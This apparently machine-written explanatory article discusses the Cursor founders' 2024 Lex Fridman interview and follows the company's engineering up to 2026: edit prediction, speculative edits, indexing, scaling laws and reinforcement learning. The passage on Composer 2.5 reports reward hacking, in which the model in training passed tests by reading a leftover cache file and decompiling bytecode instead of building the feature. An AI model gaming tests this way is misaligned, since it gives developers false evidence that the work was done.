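# The Cursor founders' 2024 Lex Fridman interview on the future of programming

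## The interview, its speakers and the weight of their testimony

On 6 October 2024 the American podcaster Lex Fridman published an interview with the four founders of Anysphere, the company that made the AI code editor Cursor. *Cursor Team* (2024) is episode 447 of the Lex Fridman Podcast and is subtitled "Future of Programming with AI". Over about two and a half hours, Michael Truell, Sualeh Asif, Arvid Lunnemark and Aman Sanger explained how Cursor worked, commented on research at the large AI laboratories and said how they expected programming to change. Weeks earlier, OpenAI had released o1, a model that works through a problem at length before answering. Sanger still preferred Anthropic's Claude Sonnet for most coding because he thought it was better at inferring a programmer's rough intent.

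The four were classmates at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and incorporated Anysphere in 2022, according to NeuronFeed's *Arvid Lunnemark*, an entry in an online founder directory. Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Cursor Team* shows a rough division of labor. Truell, the chief executive, described the company's history and the product's direction. Sanger took most of the questions about models and how to train them. Lunnemark spoke about prompts, agents and proofs that code is correct, and Asif spoke about the interface and the system that indexes a customer's code.

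### Editors, models and changes to code

Truell described a code editor as a souped-up word processor for programmers. Code has a strict structure, so the editor can do things that a word processor cannot do with prose, such as color the different elements, jump from a name to its definition and flag simple errors. VS Code, Microsoft's free editor, is one of the most popular. A company that wants to add AI to it can write an extension, which runs inside the editor and can change only what Microsoft allows, or it can copy the published source code, alter it freely and maintain the result itself. Cursor began as this kind of copy, which programmers call a fork.

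A language model predicts which token is likely to come next in a text, and it writes by adding one token after another. Tokens are short words, parts of words or, in code, often brackets and other symbols. The prompt is the text the model receives for a given answer, and the context window is the number of tokens it can handle at once. In an editor, the prompt usually contains much more than the programmer typed. Lunnemark said that documentation, files and the earlier conversation might belong in it.

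When context windows held about 8,000 tokens, Anysphere wrote a system called Priompt to choose what to include in a prompt. It gave the highest priority to the line the programmer was working on, subtracted one point for each line of distance from it, and kept as many of the highest-priority lines as would fit. Larger windows made this selection less pressing but still useful, because, Lunnemark said, a full window slows the answer and confuses some models.

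Training sets a model's internal numbers using large amounts of data, and inference runs the finished model to answer a request. A company can therefore build a product on models it did not train, as Anysphere partly did. It sent the harder reasoning to other laboratories' frontier models and trained its own smaller models for narrow jobs, including Tab, which predicts the programmer's next edit, and Apply, which merges a frontier model's sketch of a code change into the file.

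An agent is a language model that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a terminal. Lunnemark's example of a task for one was a bug in Cursor itself, where copying and pasting sometimes failed in the chat box. He wanted to describe the bug in two sentences and leave an agent to find the right files, reproduce the bug, fix it and check the fix. He would then review the result a day later. Agents in October 2024 made impressive demonstrations, he said, but were "not yet super useful for many things".

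He would have reviewed a diff, a display that marks removed lines, usually in red, and added lines, in green. When several people share a codebase, a programmer normally submits a change as a pull request, which a colleague reads before it is merged. Sanger had a low opinion of this kind of review, in which people spend a long time on unfamiliar code and still miss bugs. Asif expected the burden to grow because better models would propose larger changes for humans to verify.

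### How the company began

Truell said the story began in 2020, when OpenAI published its papers on scaling laws, formulas that predict a model's error from its size, data and compute. He took them to mean that models would keep improving with more compute and data even if nobody had another good idea. Some of the future founders began to discuss how that would change different kinds of office and professional work. Truell asked Sanger why scaling alone should not bring massive gains. Sanger said he went through anger and denial before he accepted the argument, and he later owned a T-shirt with the charts and formulas on it.

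The second step was the 2021 beta of GitHub Copilot, an extension that suggests the next few lines of code. All four founders were using Vim, an old keyboard-driven editor, at the time. Sanger recalled moving to VS Code because Copilot ran nowhere else. Asif considered Copilot the first real consumer product built on a language model. The group started making narrow tools of its own. They worked on one for financial professionals who use Jupyter notebooks (documents that mix code, results and text), and experimented with using models to find faults in code without running it.

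The group expanded its plan after getting early access to GPT-4 at the end of 2022. Truell said the improvement over earlier models felt enormous and persuaded them that all programming would eventually be done through such models. A tool for one profession now seemed too small, and they wanted to build a new programming environment.

Fridman asked why they had not simply written an extension, as many others had. Truell answered that the choice had seemed almost obvious, because they expected models to change how people build software and an extension would have limited them to what Microsoft's editor allowed. Asif said that, as a user, he had been frustrated to see the models improve while Copilot stayed the same. Sanger argued that each jump in model ability makes new features possible, so a lead of even a few months makes a product much more useful. He doubted that Microsoft could keep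 pace with a startup. Lunnemark thought it helped that the same people designed the interface and worked on the models behind it, and Asif said the two jobs were done 18 feet apart.

The dates this account gives for outside events are right, but the founders were telling the story after the product had succeeded, and such stories tend to leave out the hunches that failed. They did include a bet that Sanger lost. In June 2022 he bet that an AI system would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the main contest for school students, by the summer of 2024. Asif, who had competed in it, thought him "delusional". Google DeepMind's system came within one point of gold in 2024, and Asif conceded that his own view had been much further off.

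### What became of Anysphere

In April 2026 Anysphere announced a partnership on model training with the AI arm of SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company. In June SpaceX signed a binding all-stock agreement to buy Anysphere for $60 billion, as Dina (2026) reported in *SpaceX makes its $60bn Cursor takeover official*. Truell, who was still chief executive, welcomed the deal, according to Combs (2026) in *Cursor CEO 'excited to join forces' with SpaceX*. The purchase closed on 14 August. Cursor (2026) said that day that the main benefit was access to SpaceX's computing power, which would allow stronger models that cost less to run. Musk told Cursor's staff the same day that SpaceX's AI unit had fallen behind its competitors, according to The Information's *Inside Musk's First Address to Cursor*.

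Cursor became Grok Build on 30 November 2026, as Bonifacic (2026) reported in *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified*. Musk's AI company, xAI, had earlier given that name to its own terminal-based coding agent, described in *Introducing Grok Build*. With the renaming, the window in which users direct agents stopped depending on the internal architecture of VS Code, according to *Cursor更名Grok Build* (2026), a report from the Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网). The company says that the new window can run dozens or even hundreds of agents in parallel, and that a small team rebuilt it in weeks with the help of agents. The conventional editor remains available, as do models from other companies. The founders' 2022 decision to build on VS Code therefore still holds for the editor, but no longer for the agent window. Asif's worry about checking also remains current. Smith (2026), in *SpaceX Renames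 Cursor Grok Build, and Agents Did the Heavy Lifting*, calls verification the field's growing bottleneck.

### What the founders were in a position to know

Fridman was a friendly interviewer. He had recently started using Cursor, and it had written three functions for him so well that he wanted a button to tip the company five dollars. The podcast's episode page does not list Anysphere as a sponsor, but the founders were describing a product they sold, and Fridman did not ask for the data behind their figures. How far to believe them depends on whether they were reporting on their own system, talking about someone else's, or making a prediction.

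The founders had direct knowledge of their own system. When Sanger said that Anysphere had trained a separate model to merge edits, or Asif explained how the company kept its index in step with a customer's files, there is little reason to doubt them. Their word is weaker evidence that the design beat the alternatives. Sanger said that simple text matching, the alternative to Apply, fails at least 40% of the time. He did not say which matching method he meant, on what files, or what counted as a failure, and he was talking about other companies' imitations of his own feature. His claim that Tab outperformed frontier models may well be true, but it rests on Anysphere's own tests of the task it had trained Tab to do.

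Lunnemark's figure that more than 80% of users were on Windows is easier to accept, because a company can count this from its own records and the figure doesn't make Cursor look better. He did use it to support an argument, however, when explaining why Cursor did not run its models on customers' own machines, many of which were not very powerful.

The founders had reasonable grounds for relying on private tests. Truell pointed out that SWE-bench, a public benchmark that asks models to fix real problems in open-source projects, had leaked into the training data. Models could name the right files and functions without being shown the code. Anysphere therefore used its own tests and its staff's impressions. These probably gave the company a better guide to its product than a contaminated benchmark would have, but outsiders could not inspect them.

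The founders' admissions about Cursor's limits deserve more trust than their boasts, because they had no commercial reason to make such admissions. Truell said that the company had put o1 into Cursor but had not yet found a use for it that its own programmers relied on every day. Sanger said that even the best models were very poor at finding bugs when simply asked to, and that Cursor could not yet run code, read the error and try again in a loop. Lunnemark conceded that Cursor did little in the background while the user worked, apart from preparing prompts. The Shadow Workspace, a hidden window in which a model could try out changes and see the resulting error messages, was still an internal experiment.

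The founders knew much less about other laboratories, and they often said so. Sanger said that nobody outside the big laboratories, and perhaps nobody outside OpenAI, really knew how o1 worked, and then sketched how he might build a competitor. Truell suggested that OpenAI hid the model's reasoning to stop rivals from training on it, but called the idea "completely speculative". Asked how he would spend ten trillion dollars on better models, Sanger replied that he would waste much of it because the large laboratories kept many details of training to themselves. The weakest item was a rumor Sanger passed on, someone's guess that Claude seemed worse at times because Amazon's servers ran a compressed version. Remarks like these are evidence of what well-informed engineers suspected in late 2024, but not of what OpenAI or Anthropic did.

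Some of what the founders said about outsiders was more than guesswork. When Sanger called OpenAI's first scaling-law paper slightly wrong, he was discussing published work that anyone can check. His ranking of the coding models was an informed customer's judgment, based on using them in a product every day, but it was shaped by what Cursor needed from a model.

Readers have to judge the forecasts by the founders' reasons and by what happened afterwards. Some forecasts were precise enough to be proved wrong. Asif guessed that AI would do work worthy of a Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, between 2028 and 2030. Lunnemark expected programmers to stop writing tests, because a model would propose a formal specification for each function and then prove that the code met it, but he gave no date. Truell immediately objected that much of what people want from software is hard to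 put into a specification, and Sanger asked how anyone would prove things about the outside services a program depends on. These exchanges suggest that the four had not agreed on their answers in advance.

The founders did agree that programmers would stay in control for a long time, an expectation that suited their business because Anysphere sold a tool to programmers. Truell introduced the idea as a future that the company was "really excited about", so it was as much a product plan as a prediction.

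## Engineering evidence: how Cursor predicted and applied edits

Tab and Apply had to be fast as well as accurate. The programmer still accepted or rejected each change, so a slow answer could take more time than it saved. Lunnemark said in the interview that the team threw out many experiments because they weren't fun, and that being fun largely meant being fast.

### Tab

Ordinary autocomplete continues the text at the cursor. Anysphere wanted Tab to predict the programmer's next whole change, including changes to existing code, and where the programmer would go next. When a programmer adds an argument to a function, for example, the edits to the lines that call it may contain almost no new information, but someone still has to type them. Asif called these "zero entropy" edits, entropy being a measure of unpredictability. He wanted users to press Tab to accept one change, again to jump,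 say, 18 lines down, and once more to accept the next change. The team competed internally over how many presses it could get out of a user.

Sanger thought edit prediction would work because language models predict code better than prose, per character, and he expected edits to existing code to be even more predictable. Jumps to other files and suggested terminal commands were still hoped-for features in 2024.

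A Tab request has a long prompt and a short answer because the model needs a lot of code as context to change a few lines. Sanger said that this called for a small model, and that a sparse "mixture of experts" suited it best. This kind of model contains many sub-networks but sends each token through only a few of them, so it can store more knowledge without using much more computation to read a long prompt. Sanger said that using one substantially improved Tab's performance on long prompts, but he gave no sizes or measurements.

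Even a model that needs little compute would be too slow if it reprocessed the whole prompt after every keystroke. For each token, a language model computes two lists of numbers, called a key and a value. To process a new token, the model computes a query, compares it with all the earlier keys, and takes a weighted mix of the corresponding values. The earlier keys and values stay the same when text is added at the end, so the server can keep them in memory, in a store called the KV cache. If 10,000 tokens are already cached, only token 10,001 has to pass through the model.

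The cache is valid only up to the first changed token, because each token's keys and values depend on everything before it. Text that changes with every keystroke should therefore go near the end of the prompt. Sanger said Anysphere had to design its prompts around the cache, because otherwise each keystroke would delay the answer and overload the company's processors.

Cursor also did some of the work before the user asked for it. When someone began typing an instruction, Cursor could send the current file to the model, which Sanger called cache warming. By the time the user pressed Enter, the model had only a few new tokens to read. Cursor could also compute the next Tab suggestion in advance by assuming that the user would accept the current one. If the user accepted it, the next suggestion appeared immediately; otherwise, the computation was wasted. Asif wanted to prepare ten possible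 continuations, since the user was much more likely to choose one of ten than the single most likely one.

Preparing more answers takes more memory, so the founders were interested in smaller caches. A standard model performs many lookups in parallel, each with its own cached keys and values. Multi-query attention makes all the lookups share one set of keys and values, and grouped-query attention keeps a few sets. A method from DeepSeek stores the keys and values in compressed form and expands them when needed. Sanger said these methods did not speed up the first reading of a prompt. They let a server keep more prompts in memory and handle more requests at once without generating text more slowly.

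### Why merging needed its own model

Apply's output was long because the merging model wrote out the complete file, but most of it was copied from the existing file. Sanger said that frontier models were good at sketching a change but made silly mistakes when writing a diff, such as miscounting lines in very large files. A standard diff gives the position and length of each changed block, so one wrong number can make it unusable.

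Cursor had described the system in a 14 May 2024 post, *Editing Files at 1000 Tokens per Second*. The company soon took the post down, according to Bind's *How Cursor AI Implemented Instant Apply*, which reproduced the post's method. The post gave two more reasons for rewriting whole files. A longer answer gives the model more computation to find the right solution, and training data contains many more ordinary files than diffs.

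Anysphere fine-tuned Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, largely on examples that GPT-4 had helped generate. It then tested the new model on about 450 edits graded by Claude 3 Opus. The model scored almost as high as Claude 3 Opus and higher than GPT-4 Turbo. But every file in the test had fewer than 400 lines, so the test gives little evidence of how the model handles the very large files where Sanger thought frontier models were weakest.

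The evidence behind Sanger's 40% failure rate for simple text matching remains unpublished, but Jiang, Cai and colleagues (2026) tested something close to it in *AiXapply*. They gave DeepSeek-V3.2 one attempt at each of 1,637 edits based on real code changes. The model succeeded 56% of the time when it wrote a standard diff, 75% when it named the old text and its replacement, and 92% when it rewrote the whole file. The team had discarded edits that large models repeatedly failed to merge by rewriting the whole file. This favored full rewriting, but it removed only 2.4% of the examples.

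A 40% failure rate is therefore believable for a fragile method but looks high for a better one. The comparison is loose, because Sanger was talking about fitting a rough sketch into a file, while DeepSeek-V3.2 had been told which format to write.

Full rewriting was also the slowest method. DeepSeek-V3.2 took 109 seconds on average, compared with 14 for a diff. Jiang and colleagues then trained a model with only 4 billion parameters solely to merge edits, and it reached 94% in 1.45 seconds. This is good support for Anysphere's decision to train a specialist model, though Jiang's team was testing its own product, made for the coding assistant aiXcoder.

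Sanger also argued that Apply saved money because the most expensive model had to write fewer tokens. Wang, Yang and colleagues tested this in *Cascaded Code Editing* (2026), using DeepSeek-R1 as the planner and a fine-tuned model with 14 billion parameters to merge the edits. Compared with R1 working alone, the pair scored 11.1% higher on a public editing benchmark, took 13% less time and cost 19% less. The savings were probably modest because R1 writes so much reasoning before it answers, which a merging model can't shorten. Small models without special training often merged badly. One with 7 billion parameters dropped functions it should have left alone.

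### Speculative decoding

Rewriting a file of several thousand tokens to change a few lines would normally be very slow, because a language model runs once for every token it writes. In each run, the processor fetches all of the model's parameters from memory. When it is serving few requests, this takes longer than the arithmetic, which leaves spare computing capacity, so checking several tokens in one run takes about as long as writing one.

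*Fast Inference from Transformers via Speculative Decoding* (Leviathan, Kalman and Matias, 2022) describes a way to use that capacity. A small, fast model generates a draft of the next few tokens, and the large model computes its own probabilities for all of them in a single run. The system checks the draft from left to right and keeps each token with probability min(1, p/q), where p is the large model's probability for that token and q is the small model's. At the first rejection, it discards the rest of the draft and draws a replacement from the tokens that have a higher probability under the large model than under the small one, in proportion to the difference. The output has exactly the same distribution as output from the large model alone, so generation is faster with no loss of quality.

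How much this helps depends on how often the guesses are right. If each guessed token has the same chance α of acceptance and the guess is γ tokens long, one run of the large model yields on average

(1 − α^(γ+1)) / (1 − α)

tokens. With an acceptance rate of 80% and five guessed tokens, that is about 3.7. Leviathan and colleagues measured speeds two to three times those of ordinary decoding with the same model, Google's T5-XXL. Chen, Borgeaud and colleagues (2023), in *Accelerating Large Language Model Decoding with Speculative Sampling*, developed the method independently at DeepMind. They made Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, about twice as fast at summarizing and 2.5 times as fast at writing code. Longer guesses soon stopped helping. The small model needed time to write them, and the later tokens counted only if all the earlier ones were right.

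### Speculative edits

In an edit, the old file is a very good guess at the new one, so Anysphere used it in place of a small model's guesses. As Sanger described it, the system feeds the original code to the model in chunks and checks each chunk, in one run, against what the model would have written. Where the model's output differs from the original, the model generates new tokens one at a time. Once enough of these match the old code again, the system goes back to checking chunks. The user sees the file being rewritten very quickly and, as Asif pointed out, can start reviewing it before it is finished.

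For example, suppose 40 tokens in a 4,000-token file have to change, and the system checks the file in chunks of 32 tokens. The 3,960 unchanged tokens would need about 124 runs and the 40 new ones would need one run each, so the edit would take about 164 runs instead of 4,000. If every run took equally long, the edit would be about 24 times as fast.

That count leaves out the steps needed to find the right place in the old file after each change. If the 40 tokens are spread over ten places and the system resumes guessing only after eight tokens match, the total rises to roughly 250 runs. The amount of change matters even more. *QiMeng-PRepair* (2026), a paper on repairing code, replaces the rejection rate in the formula above with the edit cost, roughly the share of code that changes. For chunks of 32 tokens, the formula then gives about 28 tokens per run when 1% of the code changes, but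 fewer than 10 when 10% does.

Measured gains are smaller for other reasons too. Checking 32 tokens takes much more arithmetic than writing one, and as Sanger noted, the extra work adds almost no time only while the processor has spare capacity. A server handling many requests at once has less of it. The model also has to process the file and the conversation before it writes anything, and speculation doesn't shorten that wait.

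Fireworks AI, which ran the model for Cursor, reported a speed of about 1,000 tokens per second. It called this about 13 times as fast as plain inference with Llama-3-70b, which implies a baseline of roughly 77 tokens per second. It also reported a speedup of about nine times over Cursor's previous system, but that system ran GPT-4 and already used speculative edits, so this figure mostly reflects the change of model and server. Cursor's post used the same number for a different comparison, crediting speculative edits with a gain of "up to" nine times over ordinary full-file rewriting, according to ELab Team's *How Fast‑Apply AI Models Revolutionize Code Editing with Speculative Decoding*, another repost. All these numbers come from Cursor and its supplier.

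A later academic paper, *Reuse or Generate?* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), supports the idea and gives a better estimate of the speedup. Ordinary speculative decoding made two open coding models 1.5 to 1.8 times as fast. Also using the original code as a guess made Qwen2.5-Coder 4.7 to 6.9 times as fast and DeepSeek-Coder 6.7 to 11.5 times as fast, and the edits were correct exactly as often as before. DeepSeek-Coder's figures are higher partly because it sometimes ignored the instruction and returned the file unchanged, which the system could confirm almost instantly. The speedup was smaller for edits scattered in small pieces.

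The idea was older than Cursor's post. Leviathan and colleagues suggested in 2022 that a system could copy its guesses from the conversation when a user asks for changes to a story or a function. In *Inference with Reference* (2023), Yang, Ge and colleagues at Microsoft built a system that copied from a reference text and more than doubled generation speed. Anysphere added much longer guesses for whole files and a model trained for the task.

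OpenAI later offered developers a similar option, in which they send the text they expect the model to return. OpenAI's *Predicted Outputs* warns that customers still pay for rejected tokens. In a small test in November 2024, the programmer Simon Willison cut a request from 5.2 to 3.3 seconds but paid 72% more, because the model accepted only 49 tokens of his prediction and rejected 107. Microsoft's *Predicted outputs* says a poor enough prediction can make the response slower.

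### Apply after 2024

Some developers still use a separate model to merge edits. *No One-Size-Fits-All* (2026) lists planning with a large model and applying with a small one as one of the three main strategies for editing code with language models. At aiXcoder, a specialist model cut the average merging time from 50 seconds to 1.89 seconds. Other researchers are trying to improve the diff instead. *To Diff or Not to Diff?* (2026) proposes diffs built from complete units of code, because models handle the scattered fragments of a conventional diff badly.

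It is less clear what Cursor itself did. A reply in *We shipped several upgrades to the Apply model*, a thread on Cursor's forum, described the apply model as "our own custom model". ELab Team's account of Cursor's editing tool shows how this could fit with agents. One model passed the tool an instruction and partial code, and another produced the file. In October 2025 Cursor introduced Composer, its own model, trained to call editing and search tools directly. The announcement, as Willison quoted it, leaves open whether the editing tool still used a second model to merge the edits.

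Sanger's complaint about frontier models is now partly out of date. Willison (2026) relayed a report that newer Claude models sometimes added invented fields when calling the edit tool of Pi, a coding agent. Pi rejected those calls because of their format, although the edits inside them were usually correct.

### The codebase index and the case against local models

Before a model can edit a large project, it has to find the relevant code. Cursor split a customer's files into chunks and sent them to its servers, which turned each chunk into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for code with similar meaning. A programmer who only vaguely remembered what some code did could then find it by describing it. Asif and Sanger said that the company stored the embeddings but none of the code.

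The index had to keep up with constantly changing files. Cursor computed a hash, a short fingerprint, for every file. It then combined these into a hash for each folder, and finally one for the whole project, forming a structure called a Merkle tree. If the project's hash was the same on the user's machine and the server, nothing had changed. Otherwise, Cursor compared the folders below and followed only the branches that differed. Asif said that comparing every file each minute would have overloaded customers' networks and a database of nearly 20 terabytes.

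Computing the embeddings cost more than storing them, so Cursor saved each embedding under the hash of its code chunk. When a second programmer at a company indexed the same code, Cursor could reuse most of the saved embeddings.

Fridman asked why Cursor didn't do all this on the user's own computer. Lunnemark mentioned weak Windows machines, and Asif argued that a large company's code would overwhelm even the best MacBook. Sanger thought the models were becoming too large for personal computers. A mixture-of-experts model uses only part of its network for each token, which helps on a personal computer, but the machine still has to hold the whole model, and the largest no longer fitted on a single server. Sanger also expected programmers to insist on the most capable model. That was a judgment about most customers rather than a technical limit, and Fridman replied that he would be satisfied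 with a worse model.

### Who can read the prompts

Lunnemark accepted that the work had to happen on servers, but this worried him. He expected more and more of the world's information to pass through one or two companies in readable form as models became more useful. Hackers might steal that information, but he was more concerned that companies would add surveillance for good reasons, such as stopping criminals from misusing the models, and that someone would later abuse it.

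Lunnemark's preferred solution was homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer work on encrypted data without decrypting it. The user's machine would encrypt the prompt, the server would run the model on the encrypted prompt, and only the user could decrypt the answer. He said this was still research because it required a very large amount of extra computation.

Asif gave the example of Anthropic's responsible scaling policy, which requires stronger safeguards as models become more dangerous. He expected that at the higher levels a company would want to monitor every prompt. He understood the reasons but thought it would be horrible to have so much of the world's information watched so closely. He did not know whether he trusted three model providers with it.

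Sanger asked how this differed from cloud companies already holding much of the world's data. Lunnemark answered that people give AI models personal information they would never have put online. He added that cloud customers can often encrypt their data with their own keys, while a model provider sees the plain text. The first point is stronger, because a customer's own key protects files in storage, but an ordinary cloud server also has to decrypt data to compute with it.

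The problem Lunnemark described also applied to Cursor. Its servers had to read a customer's code to compute the embeddings, even if they kept none of it, so encrypting only the prompts to the large laboratories would have left that code exposed. The two founders' concerns also conflict, because encryption that stopped a provider from spying on its users would also stop the safety monitoring that Asif considered reasonable, and neither of them suggested how to have both.

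## Theory and later experiments: scaling laws and reinforcement learning

Anysphere trained small models for Tab and Apply partly because a large model costs more every time it runs. In the interview, Sanger explained how the whole field came to care about that cost. He began with the scaling laws that had persuaded the founders to enter the field.

### Scaling laws

Training a language model takes roughly 6ND arithmetic operations, where N is the number of parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts) and D is the number of tokens of text the model reads. A laboratory with a fixed amount of compute must therefore choose between a larger model and more text. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues at OpenAI favored larger models. Their results implied that a laboratory with ten times the compute should make its model 5.5 times as large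 and use only 1.8 times as much text.

Sanger thought this advice was slightly wrong because of the learning-rate schedule, which sets how strongly each training step changes the model. He credited DeepMind's Chinchilla work with the correction. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models and fitted the results to

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

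Here L is the average error in predicting the next token. E is the error that would remain with an infinitely large model and unlimited text, and the other two terms shrink as the model and the data grow. The fit gave E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. The team concluded that model and data should grow at about the same rate, which works out to about 20 tokens per parameter. Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens, outperformed DeepMind's earlier Gopher, which was four times as large but was trained on about a fifth as much text.

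Sanger was half right to blame the learning-rate schedule. In *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024) reproduced OpenAI's result and then removed the causes of the error one by one. OpenAI had not counted the computation in the model's last layer, had raised the learning rate too slowly at the start of training for small models, and had not tuned other settings to each model's size. The slow start is part of the schedule, but the way the rate falls later, which Hoffmann's team had suspected, made little difference.

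Both laws minimize the compute used in training and leave out the compute needed to run the model afterward. Running a model takes about 2N operations per token, so a company with many users may prefer to train a small model for much longer than the formula's optimum. Meta trained Llama 3 8B on about 15 trillion tokens, roughly 1,900 per parameter. With the same training compute, Meta could have trained a model of about 77 billion parameters on 1.5 trillion tokens. With the constants above, the formula predicts an error of 1.95 for the small model and 1.93 for the large one, which would take nearly ten times as much compute to run.

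These predictions apply the formula far outside the range of models used to fit it. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, also found mistakes in the original fit, and their corrected constants widen the gap from 0.02 to about 0.05. Even with the wider gap, the small model is only slightly worse, and the saving is large.

Sanger expected developers to weigh other factors too. Someone who mainly wanted to get answers about very long texts using little compute might choose a state-space model, which handles length efficiently, even if it took ten times as much compute to train.

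### Distillation and test-time compute

Overtraining small models takes a lot of text, and Sanger said the field was starting to hit a "data wall". He hoped that distillation would partly get around it. In ordinary training, a model learns only which token came next, while in distillation, a small model learns to match the probabilities that a larger one assigns to every possible token. If the larger model gives one token 60% and another 30%, the small model learns that both were reasonable, so it gets more information from the same text. Sanger's example was Google's Gemma family, in which he said a smaller model learned from one with 27 billion parameters.

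Test-time compute offered an alternative to training larger models. Sanger guessed that perhaps 1% of questions, or only 0.1%, needed the intelligence of a model with 100 trillion parameters. Training such a model and then hardly using it seemed wasteful to him. He preferred to train a smaller model that could handle the other questions and let it work longer on the hard ones, as o1 did. But nobody had a good way to tell which questions were hard, and he suspected that recognizing them might require the stronger model.

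### Pass@k and the training of Tab

A system can also spend more computation by producing many answers instead of one long one. Researchers call the chance that at least one of k answers is correct pass@k. If each try succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

If tries are independent, a model with a 10% chance of solving a problem on each try has a 65% chance of solving it at least once in ten tries. Real tries are seldom independent. A model that always solves one problem in ten and never solves the other nine also averages 10% per try, but it still solves only 10% of the problems when given ten tries at each.

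Extra answers are useful only if someone or something can pick out the good one. Asif said that reinforcement learning takes advantage of the difference between a model's first answer and the best of many. During training, Tab produced up to 100 suggestions for the same situation, and Anysphere rewarded the ones people would like more and penalized the others. Afterwards, the model was more likely to produce a good suggestion on its first try. Sanger added that a small model trained this way could match a larger one, which made Tab faster.

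Collecting human ratings for so many suggestions would be slow. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a developer uses a large set of ratings to train a reward model, which then scores new outputs. Another approach uses a language model to judge outputs. Sanger said Anysphere combined the two approaches. A language model usually picked the better of two Tab suggestions, and 50 to 100 human examples were enough to adjust its choices.

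By 2025 Anysphere was learning directly from its users. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, described a system that handled more than 400 million requests a day and recorded which suggestions users accepted. They wanted Tab to stay silent when it could not guess what the programmer would do next. In their simplified example, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one costs 0.25, and silence earns nothing. If the chance of acceptance is p, showing a suggestion earns on average

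0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

The model earns the most reward on average by showing a suggestion only when it has more than a 25% chance of being accepted. The real reward also depended on the suggestion's length and the jumps that might follow.

This method needs data from the current version of the model, because users' reactions to an older version don't show how they would respond to the new one's suggestions. Anysphere released a new version, collected reactions and was ready for the next training step within two hours. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. If that increase is relative to the old rate, users accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01), with fewer interruptions. That is an improvement, but the figures don't show that Tab had become better at predicting difficult edits.

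### Synthetic data and the problem of checking

Sanger divided synthetic data, meaning training data that a model produces, into three kinds. One is the output of a strong model, used to teach a weaker one. He thought this could never make the weaker model more capable than the stronger one, but it could transfer an expensive model's skill to a small, fast one.

Another kind uses problems that are easier in one direction than the other. Planting a plausible bug in working code is easier than finding one, so a fairly weak model can plant thousands, and a developer can use them to train a better bug finder. In the last kind, a model generates many answers, and a test or proof checker keeps only the correct ones for further training. Sanger expected the largest gains from this approach.

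Sanger's argument depends on solutions being easier to check than to generate. He cited the belief among computer scientists that P does not equal NP, which would mean that for many problems a computer can check a solution quickly but cannot always find one quickly. This supports his argument in the case of theorems written in a formal language, where a program can check every step. It is less relevant to ordinary software requests, which may have no agreed test of success. Sanger acknowledged that a perfect verifier for open-ended tasks would be very hard to build.

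Anysphere later combined planted problems with automatic checks. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* (May 2026) reports that the company's new coding agent trained on 25 times as many synthetic tasks as the previous version. For some of these tasks, an agent deleted a feature from a working codebase and the model being trained had to rebuild it. The existing tests determined the reward.

The model found ways to pass the tests without doing the intended work, which researchers call reward hacking. In one task it worked out a deleted function's signature from a leftover cache file. In another it decompiled Java bytecode to reconstruct a missing interface. The tests could show that the code worked, but not that the model had designed the feature itself.

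The same release complicates Sanger's view of distillation. When the model made a specific mistake, such as calling a tool that did not exist, Anysphere added a hint to the text at that point and computed what the model would have done with it. It then trained the model to behave that way without the hint. The teacher was the same model as the student but had the hint, so the student could improve on its earlier behavior.

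### What o1-style reasoning needed

When asked how he would build a competitor to o1, Sanger said he would probably need a process reward model. This kind of model grades each step of the reasoning, rather than only the final answer as an outcome reward model does. With reliable grades for every step, a system could explore several lines of reasoning as branches of a tree and continue only the promising ones.

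OpenAI's own research made this a reasonable guess. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) used about 800,000 human labels for individual steps to train a process reward model. The model chose among 1,860 solutions to each competition problem and picked a correct one 78% of the time, compared with 72% for an outcome reward model. Sanger noted that researchers had mostly used such models to choose between finished answers. He had not seen tree search work well for code.

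Three months after the interview, the Chinese company DeepSeek showed that a simpler method was enough. In *DeepSeek-R1*, DeepSeek-AI (2025) started from a model that had not been trained to reason at length and gave it mathematics and programming problems with checkable answers. Simple rules, rather than a model grading the steps, rewarded correct final answers and the required format. On the AIME, an American mathematics contest, the share of problems the model solved on the first try rose from 15.6% to 71%. The model also learned to write longer reasoning and recheck its work.

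DeepSeek had also tried both of Sanger's ideas, grading each reasoning step and tree search. It found that steps were hard to define and to check, and that the model learned to exploit the reward model that graded them. Tree search failed because text can branch in far too many ways. DeepSeek's results show that a strong reasoning model needs neither technique, but OpenAI may still have used one or both for o1.

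DeepSeek's results supported some of the founders' other ideas. The rewards worked because checking an answer was easy, as Sanger had argued. The company also trained smaller models on about 800,000 examples from R1 and related models. A 32-billion-parameter model trained this way solved 72.6% of the AIME problems, while one of the same size trained through reinforcement learning alone solved 47%. This makes Truell's guess about why OpenAI hid o1's reasoning more plausible, because rivals could learn a lot from that reasoning.

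### Reinforcement learning for Composer

Anysphere extended reinforcement learning from single edits to whole tasks with Composer, its first agent model. According to Cursor's *Composer*, the model was trained on problems in large codebases, using the product's tools. Training required hundreds of thousands of isolated computing environments at once. The model learned on its own to write and run tests. It generated text four times as fast as models of similar ability, but GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored higher on the company's benchmark.

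According to the *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), Anysphere started with Kimi K2.5, an open model with about a trillion parameters from the Chinese company Moonshot, and trained it further on code. The model then attempted each task several times, and training made it more likely to produce responses like the better attempts. The reward depended mainly on code quality, but a length penalty lowered the reward for wasted effort, more so on easy tasks than on hard ones.

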